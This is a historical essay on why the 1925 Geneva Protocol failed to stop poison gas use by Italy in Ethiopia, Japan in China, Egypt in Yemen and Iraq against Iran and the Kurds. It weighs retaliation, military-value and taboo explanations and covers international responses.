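# Where the chemical weapons norm failed: Ethiopia, China, Yemen and the Iran–Iraq war

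## What did the 1925 ban forbid, and whom did it protect?

Between 1935 and 1988, four states used poison gas against people who could not retaliate with gas: Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen, and Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. The main European powers held large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, was in force throughout this period.

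The Protocol grew out of the First World War. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, other armies followed, and after 1918 public revulsion pushed governments towards a ban. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import poison gas. In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed a wider ban at Washington, which never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines. Governments tried again at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in May and June 1925. The conference's main convention also failed, but the Protocol, a side document of barely one page, entered into force on 8 February 1928. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) counts 146 parties as of April 2025, and the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the Protocol lists Honduras and Andorra as having joined since.

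### A ban on use alone

The treaty's main limit is that it bans only use in war, as the opening words of its full title, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* (1925), indicate. Parties accept a ban on using poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices" in war, and extend the ban to germ weapons. They may still develop, manufacture and stockpile gas. The text provides for no penalties and requires no one to help a victim. It has no inspection system, and compliance is voluntary, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Geneva Protocol* points out.

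The ban covered only use, partly because of advice the League of Nations took from its own military officers in 1920. According to Zanders, they reasoned that limiting production in peacetime would not prevent use in wartime, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Diplomats were also starting to notice that many of the poisons had ordinary commercial uses. The officers thought gas was cruel, but no more so than some other common weapons, provided that armies used it only on combatants. They considered its use against anyone else "barbarous and inexcusable". Their president then conceded that nobody could confine gas to a defined area, which undermined the distinction between combatants and others.

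### A promise between parties

The words that matter most for the four wars are a few in the middle of the text, where the parties "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders reads the Protocol as a contract: states made promises to each other, and did not each commit separately to the treaty. If one belligerent breaks the promise, the other may reply with gas, which is what "retaliation in kind" means. And a party owes nothing under the treaty to an enemy outside it, whether that enemy is a state that never joined, a colony without recognition as a sovereign state, or an insurgent group. (The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 drops this logic; its parties promise never to use such weapons under any circumstances.)

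Many governments spelled the point out in a reservation, a condition that a state attaches when it joins a treaty. Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, gives the British one in full. Britain accepted the ban only towards states that had themselves ratified or acceded, and would stop observing it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. A gas attack by one member of a hostile alliance would therefore have freed Britain to gas all of them, including those that had not used gas. The United Nations' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* (1971), a status record that France certified, gives Israel's broader reservation of 1969, under which the ban also lapses if irregular groups or individuals operating from an enemy's territory use gas.

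For states with such reservations, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. Scholars differ slightly on where that promise comes from. In a note in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), the political scientist Richard Price attributes it to the reservations and finds no such pledge in the Protocol itself. On Zanders's reading, the Protocol's contract wording already makes it a promise not to use gas first. Iran joined without a reservation, so whether the treaty allowed it to answer Iraqi gas with gas depends on which reading is correct.

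Retaliation in kind was the only sanction the treaty left to a victim. Only states with gas factories could therefore enforce the ban themselves, and the rest had to hope that another state would do it for them.

### The legal position in each war

France is the Protocol's depositary, the government that keeps the official file. Published lists of the parties disagree on some dates by weeks or months. For example, Hansard dates Ethiopia's accession to 18 September 1935, while the Dutch Treaty Database gives 7 October. This is probably because, under the Protocol, an accession takes effect when France notifies the other powers, and the earlier date seems to record an earlier step. The United Nations record uses the later date for China, and the table below does the same for every accession. A list of parties that accompanies one copy of the Protocol marks two reservations for Iraq, matching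 Britain's two, and none for Ethiopia, Egypt or Iran.

| War | State that used gas | Target | Did the Protocol apply between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy: ratified 3 April 1928 | Ethiopia: acceded, effective 7 October 1935 | Yes |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan: signed 1925, ratified only on 21 May 1970 | China: acceded, effective 24 August 1929 | No |
| Yemen, 1963–67 | Egypt: ratified 6 December 1928 | Yemen: acceded only on 17 March 1971; Egypt's opponents were one side in a civil war | No |
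| Iran–Iraq war, 1980–88 | Iraq: acceded 8 September 1931, with reservations | Iran: acceded, effective 5 November 1929 | Yes |
| Iraqi Kurdistan, 1987–88 | Iraq: as above | Kurds: Iraqi citizens, with no state of their own | Doubtful; the text covers "use in war" between parties |

In three of the five rows, the people who lacked legal protection were also militarily weak. This overlap is partly built in, because colonies, insurgents and minorities could not join a treaty between states and were also the groups least likely to own gas or gas masks. NTI says that the Protocol implicitly leaves out internal and civil conflicts, which fits the Kurds' situation exactly and much of the situation in Yemen.

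These gaps were not quite as wide as the treaty's wording suggests. The preamble describes gas as already condemned by world opinion and earlier treaties, and Japan had signed the older Hague agreements on the laws of war, so China had an argument even without a Japanese ratification. In December 1966, during the war in Yemen, the UN General Assembly called for all states, members or not, to strictly observe the Protocol's principles (listed in lagen.nu's *Geneva Protocol on Asphyxiating or Poisonous Gases*, an entry in a Swedish legal database). Most lawyers now regard the ban as customary law, binding on every state whatever it has signed, but that view took decades to settle and came too late to help the Chinese.

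A purely legal explanation does not account for Ethiopia. Italian troops invaded on 3 October 1935, four days before Ethiopia's accession took effect, but the gas attacks began in December, when the treaty bound both sides. A reservation of the British type would not have released Italy, since Ethiopia was a party and had no gas to use. In the 1980s Iran was also a party attacked with gas by another party, Iraq. Iraq's reservations would have released it from the ban only if Iran or an ally of Iran had used gas first.

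The reverse also happened: the United States did not use gas against Japan, although the Protocol did not forbid it. Neither country had ratified by 1941 (the United States did so in 1975). Price observes that the United States held back even as other restraints weakened late in the war, after President Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died and racist propaganda had made using it on the Japanese easier for the American public to accept. Whether the Protocol applied therefore did not reliably determine whether gas was used.

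### What the agents do to the body

Three kinds of chemical recur in these wars. Mustard gas burns the skin, eyes and lungs, usually after a delay. A victim may feel little for some hours before the skin reddens and blisters, the eyes swell shut and the airways become raw. Many survivors have lasting damage to their lungs or eyesight. The agent also stays on the ground and can injure people who arrive long after the attack. A gas mask protects only the face and lungs, so mustard gas does much more harm to people with bare feet and thin clothing.

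Irritant agents cause tears, sneezing or vomiting. The effects normally pass quickly, though a heavy dose or a closed space can make them fatal. Governments have disputed whether these agents count as chemical weapons. The United States, for example, used riot-control gas in Vietnam and maintained that this was not chemical warfare.

Nerve agents such as tabun and sarin disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. The pupils shrink, saliva runs, the muscles twitch and then fail, and the victim stops breathing, sometimes within minutes. Of the four states, only Iraq used them.

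### Why the European powers held back, and three explanations

Governments in 1939 expected gas attacks, and Britain issued masks to its whole population. Why the attacks never came is still disputed, and the reasons probably differ from country to country. SIPRI (1971), a large study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, separately examines Britain under threat of invasion, the Soviet Union during the German attack and Germany during the Normandy landings. Each side feared gas retaliation against its cities as well as its troops. Gas was also unlikely to achieve much against soldiers with masks, and its residue would have slowed the advance of an army that used it. The law had some effect earlier on. Price cites German evidence that legal restraints were part of the reason chemical weapons got a low priority there, which left armies less ready to use gas in the war. This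 restraint did not extend to people in German hands. Cross (2017) points out in *Long Ignored* that Hitler may have forbidden the use of gas against Allied forces, but he had millions of civilians murdered with it.

Fear of retaliation is the best-known explanation of the wider pattern, and *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984) tests it against the Second World War. If this explanation is right, a state with gas will use it against an enemy that has neither gas nor an ally willing to retaliate on its behalf. The state will stop, or never start, if the enemy gains either one, and whether the enemy has gas masks should make little difference.

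The military historian Bret Devereaux argues instead, in ACOUP's *Collections* essay on chemical weapons, that modern armies gave up gas because it does not work well against other modern armies. He estimates that a mask costs about $270 and a protective suit somewhat less, compared with roughly $700 for a soldier's rifle. No similar spending would protect anyone from a one-ton bomb. Fast-moving armies also don't want to contaminate ground they plan to cross. Gas works far better against an army that lacks masks, training and vehicles and fights from fixed positions. If he is right, we would expect armies to use gas against troops who lack protection and mobility, and to stop as those troops acquire masks, whether or not they also acquire gas.

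Devereaux adds that the value of gas depends on what other weapons the attacker has, so an army with precision weapons does not need it even against a helpless enemy. On this view, gas is a weapon that weak armies use against other weak armies. This fits Iraq, whose attempt at a war of movement had collapsed before it turned to gas. It fits Italy in 1935 and Japan in 1937 less well, because both had aircraft and artillery that their opponents could barely match.

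He also doubts that fear of retaliation restrained anyone in 1939–45, and questions whether Stalin would have worried about escalation with the German army outside Moscow. This argument has some force, but even a ruler without scruples can calculate that a gas war would kill more of his own soldiers than the enemy's. The same episode is evidence against the cruder idea that desperate regimes will use gas. Cross sees desperation as a cause of Syria's use of chlorine and sarin, and of Rhodesia's use of other chemical and biological agents against guerrillas. He may well be right about both, but Britain in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941 were also desperate and did not use gas.

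Price starts from the moral ban and asks how it came to exist. His method, which he calls genealogy, traces the meanings people have attached to a weapon over time. British officials rejected choking smoke in the Crimean War as something no honourable combatant could use. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 outlawed asphyxiating shells before anyone had developed them. The United States refused to sign, and one of its commissioners remarked that the refusal was attracting "odium". After 1915 people condemned gas as cruel but seldom compared it with what high explosive does to a body. The non-use of gas in 1939–45 strengthened the ban, whatever the reasons for it. At a 1990 US Senate hearing on Iraq, for example, someone argued that even Hitler had not used gas in battle, though nobody in the room knew why.

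In Price's account, this history produced a taboo that marks the user of gas as "uncivilized", and the taboo worked partly through domination. The Protocol itself cites "the general opinion of the civilized world". A rule with that origin protected opponents whom the great powers regarded as civilised better than it protected anyone else. On this account, we should expect states to show restraint towards recognised equals even where gas would give them an advantage, and protest abroad to be weak when the victims are colonial subjects or tribesmen. States that use gas should also tend to hide or deny it, which neither of the other explanations particularly requires.

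It is hard to tell whether states refrain from using gas because they fear retaliation or because gas has low military value, since a state that holds gas usually has masks as well. Germany and Britain had both in 1940. Ethiopia in 1935 had no gas and very little protection, so either explanation would have predicted Italy's use of gas there. Distinguishing the two requires a case in which the opponent had masks but no gas, or in which its protection improved during the war while its ability to retaliate did not change.

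## Why did Italy and Japan use gas in Ethiopia and China?

Italy and Japan began using gas regularly only after a supposedly weaker opponent had started to push back. Japan's case is the better test of the rival explanations, because the same army fought the Chinese, who had no gas and few good masks, and the Americans, who had plenty of both.

### Ethiopia: gas after a setback

The Italian invasion went well for about six weeks, then stalled south of the town of Makalle. In mid-December 1935 the Ethiopians counter-attacked. According to Aram Mattioli's study of the gas war, *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt* (2003), 40,000 men under the nobleman Ras Imru drove one Italian division back 60 kilometres. The Italian commander, Pietro Badoglio, considered regrouping his whole force on the border of Eritrea, then an Italian colony. On 22 December Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Imru's troops as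 they crossed the Takazze river.

In 1965, Imru told the Italian journalist Angelo Del Boca about an attack that came the next morning. The planes dropped strange barrels, which burst on the ground or in the water and released a colourless liquid. Several hundred of his men were soon screaming as blisters covered their bare feet, hands and faces. Others had drunk from the river and took hours to die. Peasants who had brought their herds to the water died too. Blisters usually appear after a delay, so Imru, speaking thirty years later, may have compressed the timing.

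Most Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot and had no masks. The Imperial Guard had some masks, but Mattioli notes that these gave poor protection against mustard gas, which eats through rubber. The main Italian bomb, the C.500.T, held 212 kilograms of mustard gas and burst 250 metres above the ground, wetting a strip up to 800 metres long. The air force used it to close fords and mountain passes, break up troop concentrations, and poison water and cattle.

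How much gas Italy dropped is uncertain. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) cites a US intelligence bulletin of July 1941, based on information from the British War Office, that gives 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 bombs filled with an arsenic-based irritant. Mattioli, using research in Italian military archives, counts at least 1,100 C.500.T bombs up to the end of April 1936, several hundred smaller ones, and about 300 tonnes of agent in all. Only 3,300 C.500.T bombs reached East Africa, so the American figure, if right, must include many smaller bombs.

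The casualty figures are less reliable. Grip and Hart repeat a Soviet estimate, from a 1962 book, that gas caused 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties. The total of 50,000 is hard to reconcile with the Ethiopian government's postwar figure of 275,000 dead in the seven months of open war. Del Boca thought that gas bombing killed a few thousand people by the end of April 1936, while Emperor Haile Selassie spoke of tens of thousands of victims. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

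Accounts also differ on how Italian aircraft released the gas. Haile Selassie described them spraying a deadly rain over fields and lakes, and Grip and Hart accept that Italy moved from bombs to spray tanks. Mattioli calls the spray planes a legend, and Del Boca once believed in them but changed his mind. To people on the ground, the contents of a bomb bursting at 250 metres would have looked much like rain.

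The last gas attack SIPRI reports was in April 1936, just before Italian troops took the capital, Addis Ababa. Later research reports further attacks. In *Force versus law* (1998), Rainer Baudendistel, a historian and former Red Cross delegate, cites a breakdown of some 100 tonnes of mustard bombs, apparently for the period after 5 May 1936. Mattioli traces later attacks, on resistance fighters in caves and rough country, into 1939. The earlier accounts probably stop in April because the witnesses left. Much of the evidence had come from foreign doctors working with the Ethiopian Red Cross, which ceased to exist in June 1936.

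### Italy's legal excuse

Italy argued that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal, an otherwise illegal act done in response to an enemy's illegal act. It accused Ethiopia of using expanding bullets and of savagery towards non-combatants. Grip and Hart acknowledge that both armies committed atrocities, so the accusations were not all invented.

The dates contradict Italy's claim that it used gas in reprisal. Mussolini authorised gas on 27 October 1935 as a last resort to overcome resistance, and on 16 December for "supreme reasons of defence". He did not cite the enemy's methods of war until 28 December, six days after the attack at the Takazze. Baudendistel, who sets out this sequence, calls the reprisal claim "a pure lie". Italy had also developed the C.500.T for East Africa early in 1935 and built depots there for thousands of gas bombs. The Ethiopian offensive probably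 determined when Italy used gas, but Italy had prepared to use it well before then.

### What the Red Cross and the League did

*The cross in the crosshairs*, a history of the bombing of field hospitals by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that Italian aircraft attacked a Swedish hospital in Ethiopia on 30 December 1935. They dropped about three tonnes of explosives, including 252 kilograms of mustard gas, and killed 42 staff and patients. The Italians had dropped leaflets beforehand that presented the raid as punishment for the killing of a captured pilot. In March 1936 Sidney Brown, one of the ICRC's two delegates in Ethiopia, sent the ICRC photographs of mustard gas injuries at a British field hospital, and the other delegate, Marcel Junod, reported gas all around the plain of Korem.

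The Committee kept this to itself because it wanted to stay neutral and was afraid of angering Italy. In July 1936 its president told colleagues that they had kept silent because they did not know the truth. That is hard to accept, since Baudendistel found that the head of its secretariat, Étienne Clouzot, doubted the gas reports although he could read everything the delegates sent. Italy had given Clouzot a decoration in November 1935, a month after the invasion.

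The League of Nations reacted quickly to the invasion itself. It named Italy the aggressor on 7 October 1935 and imposed sanctions in November. But the sanctions left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. On 30 December, Haile Selassie began protesting against Italy's use of gas. His government asked for an independent inquiry, money to buy weapons and an end to the arms embargo on Ethiopia. The League put off these requests for months and never condemned how Italy was fighting. It lifted the sanctions on 4 July 1936, four days after the emperor addressed its Assembly in person.

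Britain and France wanted Mussolini as an ally against Germany. Mattioli treats this as a main reason for the failure, as do Grip and Hart, who add that the League needed consensus to act. Mattioli also thinks that the two largest colonial powers were badly placed to condemn a colonial war on moral grounds. This is close to what we would expect from Price's account of the gas taboo. Mussolini paid attention to foreign opinion. The air force suspended gas attacks for a few days whenever protests grew loud and resumed when they died down, so firmer pressure might have had some effect. Italian newspapers could not report the use of gas, and Italy did not officially admit using it until 1996.

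### China: from experiment to routine

The war in China began on 7 July 1937, and the first report of Japanese gas dates from 18 July. Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* describes the early attacks as tests, partly for a future war against the Soviet Union. Many Japanese field commanders objected because they considered gas demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938 Chinese resistance had stiffened and gas had become routine. The taboo evidently had some influence even on officers whom the Protocol did not bind, though it lasted less than a year.

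Most, but not all, of the gas was irritant agents. On 13 May 1939 Imperial Headquarters issued Directive Number 452, which told units to "employ special material yellow" and study its value in occupied territory. "Yellow" was a code name for mustard gas or lewisite, a blistering agent that contains arsenic. Wakabayashi writes that historians generally agree such directives normally went out with the emperor's knowledge. A year later, Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the army commander in southern China use gas, according to Far Outliers' 2005 blog post *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare*.

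The best-known attack came at Yichang, on the Yangtze, in October 1941. After Chinese troops broke through the belt of Japanese strongpoints around the city, the Japanese fired gas shells for more than four hours and dropped over 300 gas bombs. Walter Grunden's chapter in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) gives 1,600 confirmed casualties, 600 of them killed. A Chinese military spokesman at the time gave 1,350 casualties and 750 dead. An American chemical officer who investigated found that the Japanese had used mustard and tear gas, and possibly lewisite. The Japanese historians Awaya Kentarō and Yoshimi Yoshiaki, who worked from army papers, concluded that only the gas saved the Japanese from defeat.

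For the whole war, Grunden reports counts of between 886 and 2,091 attacks and between 36,968 and 80,000 casualties. The spread has several causes:

- **Period.** The low count of attacks is close to the 876 that the Chinese government had announced by November 1941, so it probably leaves out most of the later years. The high one comes from postwar research.
- **Victims.** A Chinese study that Wakabayashi cites found that Communist troops and civilians made up almost 80 percent of those gassed. The rival Nationalist government, which compiled the wartime figures, is likely to have missed many of them.
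- **Records.** Japan ordered the destruction of its military files on 15 August 1945.
- **Copying.** A draft brief that American prosecutors wrote in 1946 gives 26,968 injured, including 2,086 dead. This differs by one digit from Grunden's lowest figure, and one of the two is probably a slip.

Counts also depend on whether the person counting treats tear gas as poison gas, which Japanese generals refused to do.

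### One army, two enemies

The Japanese army was far more restrained in using gas against Western forces. When it moved into southern French Indochina in July 1941, the army chief of staff, Sugiyama, explicitly prohibited gas, according to Far Outliers. When Japan attacked the United States and Britain that December, the army ordered its commanders not to use gas on them, according to the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer's *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946), which US officers in Tokyo compiled after the surrender. Grunden finds very few exceptions. For example, Japanese soldiers on the Pacific island of Guadalcanal used toxic smoke on two days in January 1943, probably without a plan from above.

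Grunden argues that fear of retaliation in kind was the main reason for the difference. Much of his evidence comes from interrogations that Lieutenant Colonel John Beebe of the US Chemical Warfare Service carried out in April 1946. Tojo Hideki, prime minister from 1941 to 1944, told Beebe that he had forbidden gas because of international law, America's industrial superiority, and Japan's exposed position as an island country. Tojo said Roosevelt's warnings had strengthened his view.

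Tojo and the other witnesses had reason to distort the truth because they faced, or might face, trial. They insisted that Japan had used only tear and sneezing gas in China, which Directive 452 contradicts. Tojo's professed respect for international law is hard to believe, since he had approved the use of sneezing gas there. Fear of American gas was also a convenient motive to offer an American gas officer. Beebe, who helped write the Chief Chemical Officer's report, acknowledged that the witnesses feared prosecution but still judged Tojo generally reliable. The army's 1941 orders lend Tojo's claim some support because the army issued them when nobody was thinking about a trial.

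Wartime papers also support the rival explanation. In April 1939 the Japanese army's training inspectorate published *Lessons from the China Incident*, with a chapter on how the Chinese coped with gas. Their masks were poor, many soldiers had none, and those who had them often did not know how to use them. Some had suffocated with their noses and mouths pressed into the ground to escape the smoke. The army had opened a laboratory in Shanghai in October 1937 to gather this kind of information. General Hata Shunroku, who commanded Japanese armies in China, told Beebe that Chinese troops would "break and run" the minute they met sneezing gas. American troops with good masks would not have done so.

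Grunden also mentions terrain, since gas suited an army attacking across open country in China better than one defending small islands at close quarters. Japan's wars against China and the United States therefore differed in several ways, and we cannot tell which difference mattered most just by comparing them.

The disagreement within the Japanese command is more informative. As American forces closed in, the Army General Staff wanted to use gas, especially in the campaign for the Mariana Islands in 1944, and Tojo says that he refused. If this is true, professional soldiers thought gas worth using even on well-equipped troops, and fear of the consequences stopped them. Some American officers also thought gas worth using. After heavy losses on the island of Tarawa in November 1943, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, General William Porter, asked to use it on the remaining Japanese,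 who had thorough anti-gas training. His superiors refused, partly because Hitler might then use gas in Europe. Porter's targets were dug in, and Devereaux concedes that gas works best against such troops, so Porter's request is weaker evidence against Devereaux's argument than the Marianas story, though that story rests on Tojo's word.

In a smaller parallel, Italy did not use gas on British forces in the Second World War, although it had some within reach in North Africa. Grip and Hart record that British troops captured 96 drums of a blistering agent, probably mustard gas, near Benghazi in Libya. Britain had masks and gas, so this comparison has the same weakness. Mattioli finds it telling that Europeans were never victims of gas warfare after 1918, and he connects this with racism among the invaders of Ethiopia.

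### Did Roosevelt's threat protect China?

China had no gas, but from December 1941 it was allied with the United States, which did. On 5 June 1942 Roosevelt declared that if Japan kept using gas against China or any other Allied country, the United States would regard it as an attack on itself, and "retaliation in kind and in full measure will be meted out". Grunden reports that gas attacks in China nevertheless increased in 1942 and 1943, and that the gases included mustard and lewisite. This suggests that fear of retaliation did not govern Japanese policy.

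He considers the threat largely empty, because the United States did not yet have enough gas in the Pacific to carry it out. The Allies also did not act as if they meant it. According to Wakabayashi, China's ambassador in London, Wellington Koo, submitted a written appeal about Japanese gas to the Pacific War Council in July 1942, and the other governments ignored it. Moon, in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* (1996), finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with the declared policy of retaliation. China was an obvious example, since the attacks continued and nobody retaliated.

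Japan pulled back from gas warfare in stages. Its chemical warfare school ended offensive training in 1942 because, according to staff there, the emperor worried that troops would use gas without permission. In April 1943 Roosevelt repeated his threat, now promising "overwhelming force", and said that the United States would not use gas first. In the summer of 1944, the Japanese army recalled gas munitions from field troops to rear depots, and production wound down. According to the Chief Chemical Officer's report, Japanese leaders thought that Germany might use gas in desperation and that the Allies would then retaliate against Japan too. They did not want an isolated unit to give the Allies another excuse, and were even prepared to overlook small-scale Allied use.

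This timing is some of the best evidence for the retaliation explanation. There is no sign that Chinese masks had improved by 1944, whereas American forces were coming within bombing range of Japan's cities. It also shows that a promise to retaliate on another country's behalf does little to deter attacks when the country making it lacks the means or the will. Even the withdrawal did not fully protect the Chinese. Hata and Tojo said that the policy of using irritant agents in China remained in force until at least late 1944, and Chinese documents allege attacks up to May 1945.

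### The charges that disappeared at Tokyo

In May 1938 the League's Council condemned Japan's use of gas, with no practical effect. The war crimes trial that opened in Tokyo in May 1946 gave China a second chance. Colonel Thomas Morrow, an American prosecutor, had gone to China that spring and collected witness statements, photographs and medical records. His draft brief of 13 May accused Japan of "the outlawed use of poison gas". The version of 24 May left out almost all of his evidence. It advised against over-emphasising gas, on the grounds that Japan had mostly used the milder kinds and that gas had caused a small share of Chinese casualties. It also repeated the question "How about the atom bomb?", which Tojo had asked Beebe while under interrogation.

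A second chapter in Friedrich and colleagues attributes the deletion to a few key figures in US military intelligence. Wakabayashi writes that Morrow still raised the subject in court for two days in August and was then suddenly sent back to the United States without explanation.

The motive remains uncertain. Yuki Tanaka, a researcher whose work appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*, suspected that Washington wanted Japan's knowledge of germ warfare. Wakabayashi points out that the Americans had just used atomic bombs and had been considering chemical defoliants against Japan, which made it awkward to accuse anyone else. The Chemical Warfare Service also had a reason to avoid a conviction, which might have restricted the weapons it was still developing. In November 1948 the court sentenced seven men to death, including Tojo, but held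 nobody responsible for the gas.

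## Why did Egypt and Iraq use gas, and why did nobody stop them?

Egypt and Iraq both began using gas when their wars were going badly, and each time at least one great power had reasons to overlook it. The use of gas was hard to confirm in Yemen, but UN investigators confirmed it early in the Iran–Iraq war and the attacks still grew.

### Yemen: from scattered bombs to whole villages

In September 1962 army officers overthrew the imam, Yemen's hereditary ruler, and declared a republic. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent troops to support them, eventually about 70,000. The imam's followers, known as royalists, fought on from the northern mountains with Saudi money. On 8 June 1963 eight bombs fell on the village of Al Kawma, injuring people's eyes and lungs and killing six. This is the first precisely dated attack in *Egyptian CW Attacks on Yemen* (2016), a table that the James Martin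 Center for Nonproliferation Studies drew from SIPRI's study. The table has seven entries up to the autumn of 1966 and 25 for the next eight months.

The best-known attack came on 5 January 1967 at Kitaf, a village near the Saudi border. It was also the royalist government's headquarters, according to Keesing's Record of World Events' *Continuation of Civil War* (1967), so Egypt may have had a military target there. The ICRC reported about 120 dead, many of them women and children, and the James Martin Center's table gives 140. The table also lists 125 dead two days later at "Katar", which is probably Kitaf under another spelling. Egyptian aircraft attacked Gahar and nearby Gadafa on 10 May, killing 75 people by the ICRC's count and 98 by the table's. The ICRC attributed another 243 deaths to raids on 17 and 18 May, according to Facts On File's *Yemeni Civil War* (1967). The table has the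 same 243 deaths but dates most of them to 23 May. The deaths in the table total roughly 1,500, almost certainly with some duplicates.

The Red Cross disclosed more than it had in Ethiopia, but slowly. ICRC doctors reached Kitaf two days after the attack and found signs of chemical weapons. In its public appeal on 31 January, the ICRC nevertheless referred only to "alleged use" and explained that it did not normally publish what its delegates saw. In May Egyptian aircraft bombed an ICRC convoy on the way to Gahar, although the ICRC had told the Egyptians the route. On 2 June it sent its doctors' report to both Yemeni sides, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and issued a press statement. The report became public in Washington on 27 July. It named mustard gas and phosgene, which damages the lungs. Some accounts added a nerve agent, but the James Martin Center knows of no corroboration for the claim that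 Egypt used one at Kitaf.

### Who could complain for the Yemenis?

Egypt publicly denied using gas. According to Orkaby (2013), in *Forgotten Gas Attacks in Yemen Haunt Syria Crisis*, Nasser at first also denied it in private to the American ambassador, but then said that his commanders in the field made their own decisions, which comes close to an admission.

Saudi Arabia took the matter to the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, whose replies are in the United Nations' *Exchange of Cables with the Deputy Permanent Representative of Saudi Arabia* (1967). He wrote that he had passed the allegation to Egypt, that Egypt had denied it, and that he had "no means of ascertaining the truth". On 1 March he called himself "powerless". The royalists had also sent him cables, but he would not act on them because the UN recognised the republic as Yemen's government. The republic, the only government entitled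 to speak for Yemen, was fighting alongside the Egyptians.

Egypt indicated that it would accept a UN inquiry. Britain said it would support one but would not propose it. In June, a British minister told the House of Lords that Egypt was using the gas on Arabs and that it was "for the Arabs to take the lead" (Hansard, 1967). Orkaby writes that the Soviet Union blocked any condemnation in the Security Council.

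The United States knew a good deal about the attacks but said little in public. In May it was urging the Red Cross to investigate, "in strictest confidence", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* (1967). Other telegrams, published with the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967), show that officials were anxious to stay in the background because of "sensitive intelligence and propaganda implications". When the ambassador in Saudi Arabia asked for 20,000 gas masks for the royalists, Washington refused, to avoid taking sides. On the same day, 27 July, it publicly called the attacks inhumane but did not name Egypt.

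*Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) attributes this caution to the American use of herbicides in Vietnam. That is plausible, since when British MPs raised Yemen in February 1967, a colleague immediately asked about gas in Vietnam. According to Orkaby, Washington did take one more tangible step, cutting economic aid to Egypt partly because of the gas.

### June and July 1967

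On 5 June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt and destroyed most of its air force within hours. Egypt used no gas on Israeli forces. According to the State Department, Egypt also stopped gassing Yemenis during June, then dropped dozens of gas bombs on several villages on 2 and 3 July. A raid on the town of Hajjah on 15 July reportedly killed 150.

Egypt used gas in Yemen but not against Israel in the same summer, and this restraint may have had little to do with fear of retaliation. Its gas attacks in Yemen depended on bombers, it had just lost most of its bombers, and the war with Israel was over in six days. Israel's strength could also have deterred Egypt, since Israel could certainly hit back and had been distributing masks to its population. Israel knew what to expect because it had flown supplies to the royalists in Yemen, and Orkaby (2014) writes in *The International History of the Yemen Civil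 War, 1962-1968* that this knowledge affected Israel's decisions before the war. The Protocol cannot explain why Egypt treated the two enemies differently, because Israel did not join until 1969.

The State Department guessed that Egypt "may have been encouraged" to resume the attacks by the lack of public outcry, since the war with Israel had dominated the news. Keesing's points to a simpler reason. Egypt had pulled some 15,000 men out of Yemen in June, the royalists had seized several towns, and a counter-offensive began in early July. Royalists said the gas fell on Hajjah after an Egyptian assault on the town failed.

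Éric Rouleau, a French journalist, spent nearly three weeks with the royalists that spring. One of their commanders told him that Egypt was bombing minor places to inspire fear "without alienating the Yemenis too much". This explanation fits the small targets better than Orkaby's picture of a massive campaign to terrorise the population into submission. American officials thought the gas had cowed people in some areas. The evidence on motive is weak because it all comes from Egypt's enemies, foreign diplomats and reporters, and none from Egyptian files. The last attacks the British government heard of were in July 1967. Egypt and Saudi Arabia reached a settlement over Yemen at the end of August.

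### Iraq against a larger enemy

Iran does not easily fit the idea that states use gas on the weak, because it had about three times Iraq's population and was advancing from 1982. Its only weaknesses were that it had very few allies and, at least at first, no gas of its own.

Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, invaded Iran in September 1980 and expected to win within days. By mid-1982 Iran had driven his army out and was attacking Iraq, often with massed infantry. Iran alleged gas attacks as early as January 1981, but Iraq did not begin using mustard gas on a large scale until the second half of 1983. The Wilson Center's *Part II*, from a series by Michael Brill on captured Iraqi records, quotes an Iraqi warning of February 1984 that for every harmful insect there is an insecticide. It also notes that Egyptian scientists had helped Iraq make rapid progress with its weapons.

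According to the Wilson Center's *Part I*, Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin, in 19,500 bombs, 54,000 shells and 27,000 rockets. About 100,000 Iranians were exposed. An Iranian doctor's estimate from 1989 implies about 5,000 deaths.

In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Iranian town of Sardasht with chemical weapons, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000, according to Asadzade's *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024). Asadzade calls it the first chemical attack aimed purely at civilians, but this overlooks Yemen. On 16 March 1988, a day after Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had almost captured Halabja in Iraqi Kurdistan, Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas and nerve agents on the town. Aid workers from Médecins sans Frontières found people who had died while driving,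 eating or fetching water. Iran put the death toll at more than 5,500, while a Kurdish researcher, Shorsh Resool, listed at least 3,200 people known to have died. The usual estimate is 5,000.

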